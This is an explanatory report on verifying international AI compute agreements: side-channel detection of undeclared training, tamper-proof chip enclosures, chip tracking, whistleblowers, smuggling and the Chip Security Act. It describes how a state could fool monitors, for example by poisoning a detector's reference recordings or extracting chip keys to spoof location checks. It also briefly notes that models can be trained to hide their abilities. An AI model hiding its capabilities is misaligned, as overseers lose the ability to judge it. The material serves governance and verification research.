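The Verifier cannot easily tell how long a job should take, because a chip may achieve anything from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its peak speed. Suppose the Verifier assumes 40 per cent but the Prover has secretly reached 50 per cent. The declared jobs then need only four-fifths of the chip-hours the Verifier allows, which leaves the equivalent of 2,000 of the 10,000 chips free for secret work. If the Verifier assumes 50 per cent and an honest Prover manages only 40 per cent, a fifth of the Prover's chip-hours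 will look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could help an honest Prover become more efficient.

Two other methods rely more on physical readings. The Verifier could estimate the number of operations from the electricity a chip uses, but the electricity used per operation varies with the type of calculation, the clock speed and the temperature. It could also compare power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. A Prover might respond by imitating the expected pattern, adding pointless instructions to declared code, or running hidden power cables. The proposed countermeasures are to combine several measurements, examine the code and inspect the building.

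Researchers have begun to test these ideas on real chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current a processor draws. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), their system distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar families of models. One method of disguise reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, but an additional test restored it to at least 98 per cent.

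Kimpson instead trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. On a single Nvidia H200, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

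The weak point is the set of recordings used to show the detector what is permitted, because the Prover controls the chip while the Verifier records it. The alarm threshold depended on 340 short recordings. When Kimpson added 18 recordings of training to them, the detector completely missed the best-disguised training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson recommends that the Verifier supervise the recordings and later test the detector with work that resembles what a cheating Prover would hide.

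These results make it more plausible that sensors could detect undeclared training on a chip whose normal work is well known. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, and the disguises were not designed to defeat this detector. Telling training apart from other work would also not be enough for many agreements, which would have to distinguish permitted training from prohibited training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers how much hidden computation can be ruled out using power readings. The paper reports that the limit becomes much tighter once the Verifier can re-run the declared work, which supports RAND's proposal to use the two methods together.

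### Spying and sabotage

A monitoring device could contain hidden functions that copy secrets or damage the data centre. Taps are especially sensitive because they handle the data itself. Baker and colleagues recommend that both governments use the same simple, published designs and perhaps develop them together. The Prover could watch the devices being made, scan them, and take apart a random sample. It could also keep the devices off the internet, which would make it hard for the Verifier to extract data or send a harmful command to many devices at once.

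The Verifier also needs to protect itself against the Prover, for example by using suppliers it trusts and having its inspectors examine tamper-evident enclosures. These precautions would be a large undertaking, because precise monitoring might require a tap or sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but would leave more room for error.

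### FlexHEG and the Oxford estimate

RAND's tap layer is closely related to a proposal called FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor". This processor would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out, and could sign statements about the chip's work without revealing the details.

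A FlexHEG could report on the chip's work, or it could make the chip compliance-locked, so that it would run only work shown to comply with the rules. With a compliance-locked chip, several governments might have to approve any change to those rules. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for verification, but not for guarantees about future use, because those require tamper-proofing, which still has unsolved problems.

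Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that new chips with FlexHEGs built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when they published the estimate, the change would have taken until about the end of 2028 at the earliest, and possibly early 2033. They therefore favour additions to existing equipment, such as a modified network card. Petrie and colleagues also warn that a guarantee processor can't detect what people do with a result. If a model finds weaknesses in a computer system, for example, its user might repair or exploit them. No one yet has reliable tests for models trained to hide their abilities.

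Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about the timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report. They judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach would need specialised monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified, much like RAND's external devices and trusted clusters. The estimate allows for some unfavourable conditions: developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and an agreement must cover secret military and intelligence work.

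These proposals share contributors, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Miles Brundage contributed to both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Onni Aarne to both the Oxford report and FlexHEG. The estimate of a few years depends on solving problems that RAND lists as open, including how to analyse network traffic and detect forged training records.

Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could restrict chips they could not monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would require operators to switch off AI hardware if the available methods could not give enough assurance about its use. Inspectors would then check that the hardware stayed off, which is much easier than verifying what it is computing, but the owner would lose all use of the chips.

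## Finding hidden chips and clusters

Switching off every declared chip would achieve little if a government had hidden thousands more. An enforced halt therefore depends on the fourth claim in the RAND framework, that the Prover has no undeclared cluster. A cap on the number of AI chips a country may own would depend on this claim alone, because it applies whatever the chips are doing. The hidden chips might be in a concealed room of a known data centre or in an undeclared building.

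### Following chips from the factory

Baker and colleagues would mainly track the chips instead of searching for the buildings. Owners would declare which chips they hold and where. Inspectors would then confirm the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture until destruction. Cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy could support the inspections, and owners of only a few chips might be exempt. Governments may accept tracking more readily than checks on what the chips compute, since a list of locations reveals no models or algorithms. The list could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

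Suppose a country has declared 1,000,000 chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, to an undeclared cluster. A random check of 300 declared chips has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. These are the same odds as in the scans for altered chips.

This holds only if the owner can't substitute other chips for the missing ones. On average, just three of the 300 would be in the hidden cluster. With a few days' notice, the owner could bring those three back, or put their serial numbers on spare chips. So inspectors would need to arrive soon after naming the chips, or keep cameras on them all the time.

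Honest owners lose track of chips too. If 1,000 of the million had been scrapped without paperwork, a check of 300 would find at least one missing about 26 per cent of the time. A single missing chip therefore doesn't prove cheating, and it doesn't show where the others went. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for handling ambiguous findings in general, from asking for an explanation and sampling more heavily to demanding that clusters stay off during an investigation.

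Sampling also covers only the chips on the register. Chips from a secret production line would never be on it, and chips sold before the agreement would appear only if someone declared or found them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 factories that make leading AI chips. They think governments could probably prevent covert production for years by also tracking critical equipment, such as the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Existing chips are a bigger problem, because there are millions of them and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register.

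### Locking the chips instead

A hidden cluster of compliance-locked chips would be useless even if nobody found it. One version of the lock relies on offline licensing. Locks have no effect on chips made without them, so the Verifier must first find the factories, to make sure that every new chip is locked, and then trace the older clusters. Baker and colleagues expect this search to rely mostly on people and satellite images. If it missed 10,000 older chips, locking all the new ones would not reveal them. Even locks that a state can't break are therefore only part of a second line of defence.

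Whoever controls the locks can also switch off another country's chips, perhaps during a dispute that has nothing to do with AI. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger. Another option is to let a few of the Prover's own chips issue the licences while the Verifier monitors all communication with them. The Verifier would then learn of every licence but could not refuse one, so it could not switch chips off even to stop a violation. The Prover might still fear sabotage of the chips that issue licences, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spares in highly secure places.

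### People who might reveal a cluster

Three of RAND's six layers depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think governments could use these layers soonest, because all three have precedents and need little new technology, but rate their reliability as unclear.

In the proposed whistleblower programme, the Prover regularly sends relevant staff to a building that the Verifier guards. Staff go in person because a state could watch their screens or block their messages. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so the visits don't reveal who talked. Staff can also check whether the Prover's declarations match what they know from their work. Money or asylum might encourage them to speak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips help produce, awarded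 $600 million in 2023.

Interviews might also expose people who are trying to keep the secret, if their accounts conflict. Better lie detection would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing it because governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can work without the Prover's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. Countries with weaker agencies would have to rely on what the stronger ones chose to share.

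A state could limit all three methods by involving only a small group of people it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. Baker and colleagues answer that large AI projects have needed hundreds of people. They counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Developers define "contributor" differently, and OpenAI's figure leaves out Microsoft staff.

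Those models date from 2023 and 2024. AI now writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research, so a secret project might need far fewer people. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it. With 287 people, the chance that at least one does so is 94 per cent. With 30 people, it is 26 per cent. Greater loyalty would have a similar effect. If each person's chance were 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 287 people reveals the violation would be 25 per cent.

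Automation probably weakens these methods less for a hidden cluster than for secret work in a declared one. People still have to construct the building, supply the power and replace broken equipment, and they don't need to be AI researchers. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse prohibited work and report it. People could remove that training, but whoever did so would know about the violation.

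### Satellites, site inspections and scattered training

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements because a careful state could evade both. Inspectors need to know where to look, and a satellite may miss a data centre that is underground, under water or inside what looks like another kind of facility. Still, hiding a site can create new risks for the state. For example, few companies have experience building underwater data centres, and hiding one would reveal the secret to more people.

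Decentralised training, which spreads one training run across many sites, makes the search harder. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres. Each site would have 5,000 chips and need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. The world already had about 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Even if the split made training 30 per cent more expensive, a state could afford it. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site.

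Chain-of-custody checks should hold up better, because they look for missing chips whether a cluster has 5,000 chips or 100,000. But the exemption for small owners becomes riskier. If it covered anyone with up to 100 chips, a state could spread 100,000 chips among 1,000 front companies. If training worked well across thousands of consumer devices, technical checks on AI chips would miss it. Baker and colleagues think methods that rely on people might still work, since such a network would probably need many accomplices.

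Baker and colleagues do not estimate how long it would take to find an undeclared cluster. They note that a Verifier can speed up most checks by repeating them more often, at roughly proportional cost. Suppose that inspectors in the earlier example take a sample every 90 days, and the 10,000 chips disappear just after one round. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips could do about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations before the next round, more than three-quarters of the amount that once triggered a report to the US government. Weekly samples would reduce this to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, at about 13 times the cost. Even then, inspectors would have a good chance of noticing that the chips were missing, but no guarantee, and they would still have to find the cluster.

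### Physical access and falling costs

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. They argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now, but Scher and Thiergart expected secure remote location checks to take at least two years. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in 2026, repeats that inspections could begin almost immediately.

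This is persuasive for declared sites, if governments agree to let inspectors in. It helps less with undeclared clusters, because a state would not take inspectors to them. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this, and expect searches for secret data centres to play a minor part. Like RAND, they would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory. They also warn that very capable AI could defeat methods designed today, for instance by finding new ways to make advanced chips outside the monitored factories.

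Hidden clusters get harder to find each year as algorithms become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A hidden cluster could then be a tenth of the size, and inspectors would have to check about ten times as many chips for the same chance of noticing that some were missing.

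*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study published in August, examines the same trend. In its simplified economic model, each actor weighs the value of a dangerous AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the authorities have more actors to restrain. This burden may eventually exceed what the authorities can sustain, even if the policy never changes.

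Export controls and similar measures therefore give governments limited time. Sytsma suggests extending it with enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. By that standard, watching a few factories looks better than inspecting every owner. Governments should use the time to build defences and to control whatever else someone needs to cause harm with an AI capability. Baker and colleagues likewise doubt that verification can keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced models, so that others can prepare before similar abilities spread. A permanent halt would be harder because it would have to cover ever smaller groups of chips.

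### Smuggled chips and location checks

US officials already have to look for missing chips. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026) cited an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for 45 clusters of 10,000 chips each, although the chips may be scattered among many buyers.

The number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum, and researchers have used statistical models to estimate the rest. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is undetected, and ten times if 90 per cent is. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia.

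The Bureau of Industry and Security has few resources for tracking chips through so many countries and companies, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) therefore assessed five ways to check where exported chips are: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification, a kind of geolocation, met all four criteria.

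In ping-based verification, trusted servers send signals to a chip and time its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. The weak point is the private key the chip uses to prove its identity. If someone extracts the key, a device at the approved address can answer for a chip in another country.

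The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare physical inspections with pings. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that ping-based verification still has serious limitations and that inspections would be useful for following up. He expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

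A chip's location does not show who controls it. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 2026) reports that at least two of Nvidia's California customers have Chinese owners. Their chips could be where the paperwork says and still serve users whom the controls are meant to exclude.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would legally require checks of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, compares the two versions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

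| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the assessment supports them | Commerce Secretary must require them | Commerce Secretary may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

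Under the committee text, stronger mechanisms might not be required until four years after enactment. The text also lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of mechanism, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move evidence before they arrive. Chain-of-custody sampling has the same weakness if the owner has time to bring back the chosen chips.

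Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. On 18 November, when the Act had not become law, Rehman reported that negotiations over including it were continuing and that a final text was due in December.

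The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from an MIT Technology Review interview, relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

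Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. It is plausible, since Nvidia announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. But a company might be able to add location checks and still not protect them from a determined attacker. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. This resembles the offline licensing that RAND studied in 2024, except that offline licensing does not need a connection.

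Location checks could work against smugglers but still fail against a state. Smugglers want to make a profit, so extra costs and a higher risk of arrest may put some of them out of business, which can make enforcement worthwhile even if many chips get through. But if location checks had stopped 80 per cent of the estimated smuggling in 2024 and 2025, 90,000 chips would still have reached China, enough for nine clusters of 10,000. A state can also spend heavily on extracting keys and keep inspectors away from the sites that matter.

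The committee text of the Act would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that this record-keeping should be compulsory because it could help verify a later treaty. The records would still leave out chips that stayed in the United States and chips that China made for itself.
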